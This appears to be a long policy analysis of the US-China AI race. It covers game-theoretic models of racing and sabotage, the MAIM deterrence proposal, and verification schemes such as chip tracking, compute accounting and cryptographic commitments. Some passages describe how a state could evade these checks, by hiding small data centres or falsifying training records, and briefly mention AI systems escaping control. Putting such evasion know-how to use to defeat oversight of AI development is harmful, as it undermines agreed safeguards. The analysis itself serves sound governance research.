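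The two RAND papers conflict less than they seem to. A wonder weapon or a successful strike could leave the cheated country unable to retaliate, like Fearon's dead gunslinger. Further rounds would then mainly add chances of a final defeat. In both papers, cooperation becomes more likely as shared danger increases.

### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

W and y may not be independent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race. They expect superintelligence to give the first state that builds it a decisive military advantage, and they expect rival governments to understand this. The paper argues that if both beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

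One danger is a preventive attack by China on the American project. The United States could avoid this if China did not realise what was at stake, but then China would not be racing and there would be little reason to race against it. The United States could also try to keep the project secret, but its enormous data centres would make that very hard. Or China might not attack because it expected to win the race. In that case the race would be so close that the United States could not give up any of its lead to improve safety.

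Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about losing control. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, or could intervene long before one country pulled far ahead, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability. Such a jump would leave developers the least time to find methods of control that still worked. Even if they found them, the few people in charge of a system that could defeat every foreign army might also be able to overthrow their own government.

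This is a good reply to anyone who defends racing by pointing only to the size of the prize. If the prize is large because AI will improve explosively, then y is probably large too. But the argument shows only that the two rise together, so W could still grow faster than yL, particularly for a government that wanted to dominate its rivals. Katzke and Futerman exclude such governments by assuming that states mainly seek to survive.

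They conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, their name for an assurance game. They illustrate it with a payoff of 10 for each state if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A state that defects alone gets 2, and the state it betrays gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two numbers, which would make cooperation the best choice whatever the rival does, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. This supports their claim that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

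Another example in the same paper requires much more trust. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore develops superintelligence, even though it is 80 per cent sure that China would not. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure. Katzke and Futerman are right that holding back can be rational, but whether imperfect verification would be enough depends on which example's numbers are closer to the truth.

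### Why a larger catastrophe might not slow the race

In some models, the risk of catastrophe cannot deter countries from racing. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability growth, so both countries do too little of it. The justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a future one. But this measure of security does not include the harm from a disaster, so the result follows from how the payoffs are defined.

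Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, includes the disaster and still finds that its size does not matter. Two players compete to deploy AGI worth V. The leader pays a cost I, the system is safe with probability π, and a failure costs each player K. If the follower receives a share S of the benefits, the payoffs are

leader: π(1 − S)V − (1 − π)K − I

follower: πSV − (1 − π)K

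Both lines contain the same expected loss from disaster, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a government that decides not to attack can expect to survive.

Suppose that deployment costs 10, a failure would cost each player 200, the system is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and the winner takes the whole prize, V. The leader can expect 0.8V − 50 and the follower −40. Leading beats following if V exceeds 12.5, but the leader expects to gain from deployment only if V exceeds 62.5. Between these values, players deploy a system that they expect to make them worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of failure to 400 widens the region, because the upper limit rises to 112.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5.

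The result depends on assuming that the rival will accelerate. With V at 40 and the loss from failure at 200, the leader gets −18 and the follower −40, while both get 0 if neither deploys. A player that expected its rival to wait would also wait. This is an assurance game, and the fear of disaster makes waiting attractive.

But the players may not keep waiting. Suppose both expect V to reach 62.5 next year, when the leader would break even, and each would then have an even chance of deploying first. Waiting until then gives each an expected payoff of −20, slightly worse than the −18 from deploying now. The promise to wait therefore fails today because both players know they will stop wanting to keep it. So Tan's conclusion holds if the players expect such a moment and cannot bind themselves, but not if the danger is so great that neither ever expects to gain by deploying alone.

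The model belongs to a branch of economics that studies the value of delaying an irreversible investment, but Tan leaves calculating that value to later work. Tan derives both limits by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment. The model assumes elsewhere that more time for research makes AGI safer, so including the value of waiting might give players a stronger reason to delay.

Fear can even speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is safer. Suppose the leader expects its own AGI to be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability only 0.7. Following now means a loss of 60, and the leader would rather deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". American and Chinese leaders could easily both have this incentive, since each government tends to trust its own engineers more than the other's.

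For this reason Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would stop the race. In the small game, by contrast, an accident that raised both governments' estimates of the risk from the lower value to the higher would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Which prediction is better depends on what the governments learn from the accident. They have reason to hold back together if they conclude that nobody can build such a system safely, but they may race harder if each concludes that the other was careless.

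### When one country is ahead

All the examples so far treat the two countries as equals. Roussel and colleagues instead model a frontrunner and a laggard. Each chooses between racing, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing to maximise safety. If both pause, they still develop AI slowly, and one of them eventually wins safely.

In this model, the risk of disaster depends on whether the winner raced or paused, so it affects each country's decision. A country that pauses and still wins has prevented a possible catastrophe. When the countries are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and technological uncertainty is low, a mutual pause is stable if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, a country should pause even while its rival races.

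The result changes when one country is far ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would have a 90 per cent chance of winning if both countries made the same choice. It can be careful because it would still have about a 67 per cent chance if it paused while the laggard raced. Racing against a pausing frontrunner raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. When losing control is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as victory is good, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

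If the American lead in AI is secure, Washington would lose little by slowing down, but a Chinese promise to slow down as well would be hard to believe. If the lead is small, both countries' promises to slow down are in doubt. The American lead is much larger in computing power than in AI models, so it is not obvious which case is closer to reality.

### What a commitment device would change

These models take as given how the winner will treat the loser. The RAND model represents this treatment by the gap between A and B, Tan by the follower's share, and the small game by W and D. In Fearon's account, a rising state cannot make a credible promise about this treatment. If the other side believed it, a promise not to weaponise AI could therefore slow the race without changing anyone's opinion about the technology's safety.

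The next table starts from the lower-risk version of the small game, in which both countries race.

| Change | Racing alone | Being left behind | Both racing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −8 | −4 | Race |
| The country left behind is well protected (D = 1) | 3 | −3 | −4 | The opposite of the rival's |
| The winner cannot exploit its lead (W = 1, D = 1) | −1 | −3 | −4 | Hold back |
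| Racing brings a penalty of 5 | −2 | −8 | −9 | Hold back |

Preparations like those Frelinger and Mueller recommend would mainly reduce D. They would make it safer to fall behind, but a rival would still be tempted to race. If only the United States prepared, China would race and the United States would do best to hold back. Limiting what the winner can do with its lead works better because it reduces both the temptation to race and the fear of falling behind.

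Both countries can stably hold back only if the penalty for racing exceeds 3. The penalty must exceed 4 for holding back to be a country's best choice even when its rival races. In the RAND example with R at 9, these thresholds are 9 and 18. If the game is already an assurance game, no penalty is needed as long as each country can see that the other is holding back. This is why Katzke and Futerman rely on verification. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's payoffs when its survival is at stake.

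In Root's baseline, a promise not to sabotage would fail for the same reason as a promise not to race, so a commitment device would have to make sabotage impossible or harmful to the country doing it. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, even a partial limit on the winner's advantage would help. If losing the race were worth 30 per cent as much as winning it, equally matched countries could sustain a mutual pause even when losing control was only 0.8 times as bad as winning was good, half the original threshold.

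The first of two devices Tan proposes is a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys AGI without independent safety certification. To make developers wait until deployment benefits the two players jointly, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each would suffer in a catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay. A smaller deposit would still discourage haste. But a state that expected AGI to give it complete dominance might rationally give up the money, and no custodian could be sure of keeping the deposit from such a state.

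The other device is sharing the prize. In the numerical example, giving the follower about 44 per cent of the benefits would have the same effect as the full deposit. Tan proposes a treaty that would redistribute the gains after AGI succeeds, but the leader could break this promise once it was strong enough. The follower would have more reason to trust a deal that shared benefits during development, as some proposed technology-sharing pacts would, because it would hold part of the prize before anyone had won.

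## Threatening sabotage in place of trusting promises

A government that cannot believe a rival's promise not to exploit a lead in AI can try to stop the rival from getting the lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a deterrence strategy on this idea, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of dominant AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, which should deter it from trying.

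In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They think a threatened state would instead disrupt the superintelligence project, and that it would be able to. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories was lax when they wrote, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

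*Superintelligence Strategy* gives the highest priority to deterring an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. This could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one, or produce a system that nobody controls. Either outcome would endanger other states.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a response that would escalate in steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally hostilities against other targets. A state that starts with a milder step shows that it objects and gives its rival a chance to stop.

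MAIM is partly a forecast that states will threaten each other's projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. It is also a recommendation that states make these threats more orderly by discussing which projects would provoke sabotage, building data centres far from cities, accepting inspections and not fortifying their projects against attack.

### Taking the gain out of racing

In the lower-risk game of the previous section, a country that raced while its rival held back could expect to gain 3. Suppose that sabotage stops a racing project with probability m, and that this leaves the country worse off by F than if it had never started. Racing is then worth

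3(1 − m) − mF

Holding back is better if m, the probability that sabotage works, is greater than 3/(3 + F). This threshold is 75 per cent if F is 1 and 25 per cent if F is 9.

If F were zero, racing would be worth trying unless sabotage always worked. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised this objection soon after the MAIM paper appeared, arguing that a state loses its programme whether it halts or is sabotaged, so it may as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop every project, because a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection and would have reason to avoid the research methods most likely to provoke an attack. F is also unlikely to be zero, because a state that never starts avoids paying for a data centre that its rivals would wreck.

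The size of the prize is a more serious difficulty. If racing alone were worth 100 instead of 3, sabotage that left the racer 3 worse off would have to work more than 97 per cent of the time. David Abecassis makes a similar point without numbers in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. He thinks sabotage would probably only delay a project, and that delay is a weak deterrent to a state seeking permanent dominance. That state's rivals would have to raise F by threatening things other than the AI project.

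Strategists call that *deterrence by punishment*. *Deterrence by denial*, which makes an action likely to fail, usually carries less risk of escalation. Abecassis concedes that cautious leaders might turn down a gamble that was favourable on average if they would probably lose a huge investment.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers each have a secure second strike.

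| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The attacker's cities | The rival's AI project, and perhaps more if that fails |
| When it acts | After an attack | Before the rival finishes |
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards dominant AI |
| How visible the trigger is | Sensors can detect missiles in flight | Outsiders see parts of it and may misread them |
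| Whether the response works | Almost certainly, if enough weapons survive | Uncertain, and it may only cause delay |
| Whether the target knows who acted | Nearly always | Perhaps not |

Wildeford and Delaney rely on most of these differences in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They add that developers may lose control of an AI system, whereas warheads cannot launch themselves, and that governments do not yet think in terms of MAIM, whereas both superpowers understood the nuclear standoff.

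Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these critics judge MAIM as if it relied on retaliation. They compare it instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. If sabotage stops a project, it has worked, even if nobody finds out who did it. MAIM also only has to last for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

Anonymous sabotage can stop a project, but it makes a poor warning. A rival can use the escalation ladder to back down only if it knows who is objecting and to what. A laboratory whose training run failed might blame its own engineers, and a government that suspected sabotage might not know which activity to give up. The comparison with Iran is also weak, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

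In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the nuclear peace. In the nuclear case, neither superpower could gain by striking first, because enough of the other's weapons would survive to retaliate. MAIM instead requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

A formula from Tan shows why surviving weapons matter so much. Suppose that a nuclear first strike costs I and succeeds with probability π, and that retaliation after a failed strike would cost the attacker H. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

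(I + (1 − π)H)/π

If I is 10, H is 200 and π is 0.1, the prize has to be worth more than 1,900 to justify a first strike. Doubling H, the harm from retaliation, raises this to 3,700, so worse retaliation makes a first strike less attractive. Tan thinks a race to AGI has no such protection, because the loser could not retaliate.

Under MAIM, the losing state responds earlier, while it can still act, but this creates a deadline. As Mazarr notes, a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then stop them from attacking. Each rival would therefore feel pressure to act early, while the evidence was still poor.

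### The promise behind the threat

A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if compliance will prevent the punishment. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) calls the promise not to punish a target that complies *coercive assurance*, and treats it as a commitment problem that scholars have neglected. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons in the 1990s, but its leaders came to believe that sanctions would continue whatever they did, and stopped cooperating with inspectors. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, after long efforts by Britain and the United States to reassure it. Eight years later, British and American aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Qaddafi.

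The small game can include this promise. Suppose that a state that complies still faces a probability, a, of sabotage that would cost it F. Complying is better than racing if

a < m − 3(1 − m)/F

If m is 0.8 and F is 3, a must be below 0.6. More destructive sabotage raises this limit, but never above m. If sabotage is as likely after compliance as after defiance, the target has no reason to comply, however much damage its rival can do.

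The United States would therefore have to convince China that it would leave a compliant China alone and would not use the pause to race ahead. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed arguing for MAIM, describes the strategy as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions. Chinese officials who read this might expect that if they stopped one project, the United States would only demand that they stop the next. The better prepared American agencies are to disable Chinese data centres, the harder it is for China to believe that they never will.

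MAIM partly solves this problem because each country can threaten to sabotage the other's projects. If China stopped and the United States raced ahead, China could sabotage the American project. China would need to be confident of noticing an American bid for dominance in time to disrupt it, but would not have to trust a promise about how the United States would behave once dominant. This improves on the promise that fails in Fearon's model, but it lasts only while each country can detect and sabotage the other's projects.

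### What rivals can see

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the two governments could see enough of each other's AI progress. Better algorithms can escape notice. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than leading American ones. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to interpret, and spies would have many projects to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories were developing leading models when Arnold wrote. Spying is also dangerous because an agency that can monitor a project can often steal from it, which gives each government reason to keep spies out or feed them false information.

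Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms if bids for dominance were rare. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is such a bid, and an intelligence agency detects 90 per cent of these but also raises the alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless projects. About two-thirds of its alarms would be false. A frightened government might still act on such weak evidence, because missing a real bid could be even worse than acting on a false alarm. Its rival, expecting this, might attack first.

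Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to let others see what they are doing. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames MAIM for all of the danger. But a policy of sabotage requires plans and people ready to carry them out, so a misreading that might otherwise have led to a diplomatic protest could lead to an attack.

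### Where the red line lies

Even with good intelligence, governments would have to decide which activity justifies sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that an intelligence recursion should. Abecassis thinks waiting for a recursion is dangerously late, because the necessary systems would already exist and their owner could quickly move them from ordinary programming to AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If it took less time, they say, states could use the same monitoring to enforce an earlier limit.

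An earlier limit is hard to define because a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers also cannot predict exactly how capable their next model will be, and they can improve it considerably after its main training. Since AI can take over research gradually, a state could advance by steps too small to justify an attack, much as states use salami tactics to gain territory in Fearon's model.

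Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the US power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, and states have less reason to respect a vague limit when they might cross it unnoticed.

Abecassis also finds the original proposal circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections states may not know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be harder to justify and more likely to escalate. Abecassis would rather draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can observe. Doing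 so would mean losing or delaying some of AI's other benefits.

### Protected projects and escalation

States could also make their projects harder to sabotage by spreading them over many sites or building them in protected places. In the war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed the projects but never stopped them, which is similar to the baseline result in Root's model. Such games are weak evidence about a real conflict, but they do not suggest that sabotage would be decisive.

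Partial protection of AI projects might be more dangerous than none. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is otherwise sympathetic to slowing the race, warns that if projects could resist covert sabotage and cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. A state could then no longer object to a rival's project without starting a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that protecting an AI project from sabotage would take so much time and money that it would seriously slow a state in the race. If a state protected its project anyway, while refusing to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence of hostile intentions. But a state may protect its laboratories for other reasons. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the United States and China might both benefit if each had strong security, because neither wants terrorists or smaller states to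 steal the most capable models. A government that secured its laboratories against theft would also remove its rival's means of sabotaging them.

A state that threatens sabotage might not carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American nuclear policy review that left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Attackers might not need to hit them all, though, if supply chains are as fragile as Hendrycks and Khoja believe.

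Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this as they come to understand superintelligence, just as they came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may well change this way, but a government that believed its project was peaceful would still see the sabotage as aggression. The risk of war depends on how that government responds.

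### Whether China would act and America would yield

In the IAPS paper on deterring superintelligence, Oscar Delaney, who co-wrote the critique with Wildeford, estimates the chance that MAIM will happen. He divides the forecast into three premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
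| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the estimates gives about 25 per cent. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten would give 15 per cent.

Delaney uses "near-total disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power. China might expect an intelligence recursion to cause this, whether or not the United States kept control of the result. Delaney also expects Chinese spies to follow American progress closely. But they might track the technology accurately and still misjudge its effects, particularly given Chinese doubts about superintelligence. The main argument against the premise is Fearon's claim that nuclear deterrence would survive.

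If Chinese leaders did expect it, they would have a strong motive to act, since few governments value anything above their own sovereignty and the United States has sometimes overthrown governments that opposed it. Delaney suggests this fear may have a limit, because even a dominant United States might lose more than it gained by crushing China, especially if a few Chinese nuclear weapons survived. China might also hold back because it feared retaliation, saw no obvious moment to act, or expected to catch up by stealing American models.

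The American response is just as uncertain. Most Americans would probably rather avoid a nuclear war than win global dominance, and China could make backing down easier by offering to limit its own AI. But American leaders might regard yielding as weakness, or continue their work in protected facilities. They might also think China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. Delaney treats the premises as largely independent, with the important exception that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight back.

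A RAND exercise offers some evidence that beliefs about dominance matter. Predd and colleagues asked participants to consider the danger to the United States if China reached AGI first. Participants took responses that could destabilise relations with China more or less seriously depending on what they thought China would gain from being first. Chinese officials might reason the same way about an American lead.

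Even if the forecast is correct, MAIM may still be a bad policy. Delaney points out that people can reasonably disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be, whether a slower race would give researchers enough time to make superintelligence safe, and how much worse the future would be if China helped shape it. Someone who favours MAIM might leave data centres exposed enough for limited sabotage to work, while someone who wants the United States to race would fortify them.

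### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller instead wants to prevent attacks on AI projects, and he groups the available measures into three approaches.

*Protect and preempt* means making an attack unlikely to succeed, for instance by hiding facilities, strengthening them or building spares. It can also include attacking the rival's weapons first, which could start the war the state wanted to avoid. In the earlier calculation, the alarmed government should attack if domination would be more than about 4 times as bad for it as launching an attack. If better protection cut the attack's chance of success from 50 to 20 per cent, the threshold would rise to about 10 times. But an attack with very small downsides might still be worth trying, and Mueller regards this as a particular problem for AI. Protection is also expensive from the start, and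 an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected.

*Threaten and respond* means deterring an attack by threatening to retaliate. Mueller thinks threatening only the attacker's own AI industry would often not be enough, because a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its AI projects to destroy the leader's. Nuclear weapons discourage large strikes, but a threat to answer minor sabotage with nuclear war is hard to believe, and any retaliation is difficult against an attacker who may stay anonymous.

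*Reassure and reward* means making peace more attractive. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders began a disastrous war partly because the alternative looked so bad. Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel the same. The United States could offer joint projects or greater openness, or even deliberately leave its own AI infrastructure exposed. Rewards are also promises that a state can withdraw. Mueller thinks they work best when the benefits continue over time and depend on good behaviour, which gives both sides a reason to keep the bargain.

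A government cannot pursue all three approaches fully. Protecting data centres makes it harder to reassure a rival by leaving them exposed, and sharing technology may improve the rival's ability to attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that involve few such trade-offs, including spare capacity and better ways of identifying attackers. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI, although companies seeking investment have an incentive to do so. China may not want to attack if it expects to copy American advances and use them better.

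### Resilience without a rival's promise

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy develops the protective side of this approach. It draws on the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. They want the United States to prioritise avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and to keep its long-term options open, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

Resilience is attractive because it doesn't depend on what China says or intends. A spare data centre is useful whether or not China keeps its promises, and nobody has to identify a red line or decide when a rival has crossed it. The main obstacle may be domestic. Mueller's chapter warns that private companies, which own most of the American AI industry, may resist paying for resilience if they are not convinced they need it.

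Rideout and MAIM conflict over whether AI projects should be easy to disrupt. Mueller argues that protecting an AI industry does little to threaten anyone, since it adds hardly any offensive power. This is convincing if AI remains one source of military strength among many and China's nuclear weapons still deter an attack. But if superintelligence could overcome those weapons, protecting the data centres that produced it would remove one of China's last means of stopping the United States, and China would again have to rely on an American promise.

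## Verification and agreements that enforce themselves

The United States and China would each have less reason to threaten sabotage if it could check that the other was keeping a promise not to weaponise AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this checking into two tasks. A state has to show that the computing it declares follows the rules, and that it has no large-scale computing it hasn't declared. The second is usually harder, because inspecting the data centres a state has declared doesn't prove that there are no others.

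AI makes both tasks harder than they were for missiles. The same chip can run a chatbot or plan drone routes. After a model passes a test, its owner can train it within days to attack power grids, using a small fraction of the computing power that went into its original training. The owner can also copy it to another site while the original stays in place, so inspectors would see nothing missing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language guide to the subject, says it helps to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. A cheat needs to hide only one of these. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a lie about a declared data centre and a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret one, a cheat would build a secret one.

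### When inspection becomes a threat

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse better inspection for good reasons. An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other might inspect it. Let λ be the chance that a month of secret work produces the weapon, and τ the chance that the inspecting state detects a month of work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the arming state gains from the deal, and G is how much better off it would be with the weapon than with no deal. Ignoring the cost of the work and the month's delay, the state keeps its promise if

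[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ λG

The left side of the inequality is what a cheating state expects to lose by ending the deal, and the right side is what it expects to gain from the weapon. If G is ten times S and λ is 2 per cent, inspections must catch at least 18 per cent of cheating each month. If λ is 5 per cent, they must catch at least 47 per cent.

The level of detection also has an upper limit. Suppose that the deal can offer the inspecting state at most 50, that a conflict would be worth 40 to it without inspections, and that every ten percentage points of detection reveal enough military secrets to add 3 to that value. Once detection passes 33 per cent, the inspecting state would gain more from a conflict in which it used those secrets than from the deal. Any level of detection between 18 and 33 per cent will work when λ is 2 per cent, but no level will work when λ is 5 per cent.

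Inspections create a commitment problem because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

They find the trade-off in three different settings. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use them to overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The exceptions came when both judged the risk from inspections to be mild, as they eventually did while negotiating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. So the trade-off can change, and a less revealing kind of inspection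 could make a new agreement possible.

AI looks like a bad case for a self-enforcing agreement by most of the model's terms. Software can improve quickly, which raises λ, and civilian and military work look alike, which lowers τ. Inspections could also expose valuable secrets, because an inspector who could read a leading laboratory's code could take home the advantage that the agreement was meant to limit.

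### A cartel to mark military AI

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make the full pessimistic case in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, but it occupies a small niche, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can visit a power station without learning much about the host's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are fundamentally flawed.

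One approach is for governments to stop trying to limit AI itself and instead make its military uses easier to recognise. Governments have done this before, though for other reasons. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets stood on similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos, where they could survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground, so anyone with a satellite could tell them apart.

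Vaynman and Volpe propose an AI cartel of leading states and companies. Its members would put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on distinct hardware, develop them on isolated networks and make the systems' decisions easier to audit. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same standards to buy advanced military AI, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires safeguards from countries that buy civilian nuclear technology. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets.

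A watermark can show that a marked system is military, but a state that wanted to hide a weapon would leave the mark off. The cartel would therefore still need audits, which would again risk exposing secrets. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the scheme works only if nobody can keep a secret lead for long, being first to AGI doesn't allow a state to eliminate its rivals, and the rules don't expose companies' secrets. They also assume that American and Chinese AI will stay roughly equal. The cartel could therefore reduce suspicion in an ordinary arms race, but it would be least likely to survive when one state was about to gain a decisive advantage.

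### Counting the chips

Chips are easier to check than the algorithms and data that pessimists about inspections assume a verifier has to see. They are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the essential lithography machines. Under an agreement, inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. The Chinese factories that supply Huawei would have to admit inspectors as well.

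Finding chips that already exist is harder. Of about 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but their directory of data centres gives the location of only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million would still be missing after further investigation.

How well satellites can find the missing chips depends on the size of the site.

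| Computing power, in H100 chips | Power use | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One automatic classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but no one was trying to hide the test sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government disguising its cooling and power supply could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

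The upper end of that range is larger than Huawei's Horinger site, so a hidden site could in principle rival China's largest known sites. It would still be far less powerful than the largest American site. Counting chips could therefore support a limit on the largest training runs fairly soon. The limit would become harder to enforce as better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips.

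### Accounting for what the chips did

Inspectors need to know what a data centre does as well as where it is. *Compute accounting* compares the work an owner declares with the work the chips could have done, and the owner has to explain any difference. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and normally achieve 40 per cent of that. In 90 days they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the owner declares training runs that used 2 × 10²⁵, inspectors should ask about the remaining third. If the owner says the chips were idle, power meters and other sensors can show whether that is true.

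The inspectors also need to know that the declared work is genuine. During training, the developer can save copies of the model at regular intervals and give the inspectors a *cryptographic commitment* to each copy. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the file and that no other file could feasibly match. Inspectors later pick some intervals at random, rerun the training between one saved copy and the next, and compare the results. If the developer falsified 50 of 1,000 intervals, rerunning 40 would give about an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one.

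Accounting works badly for small projects. If sensors could measure a site's activity only to within 5 per cent, a data centre with a million chips could hide the work of 50,000. A state might also adapt a legally trained model for war with far less computing power than that. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and note that narrow military systems often need much less. They also list unsolved problems, including how to recognise data designed to make a false training run look real and how to predict a workload's power use accurately. Until researchers make substantial progress on these problems, a capable state could probably get round the checks.

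### Hardware that reports on itself

Rerunning a training run would normally expose the model to the inspectors, which is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way to check the model without letting anyone see it:

1. Hardware in the American data centre, for example, produces cryptographic commitments to the code, data and models that its chips use.
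2. The United States later sends the actual files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the earlier commitments.
4. They run the tests that both sides agreed on, perhaps including some that China keeps secret so that nobody can prepare for them.
5. Only the results leave the building.

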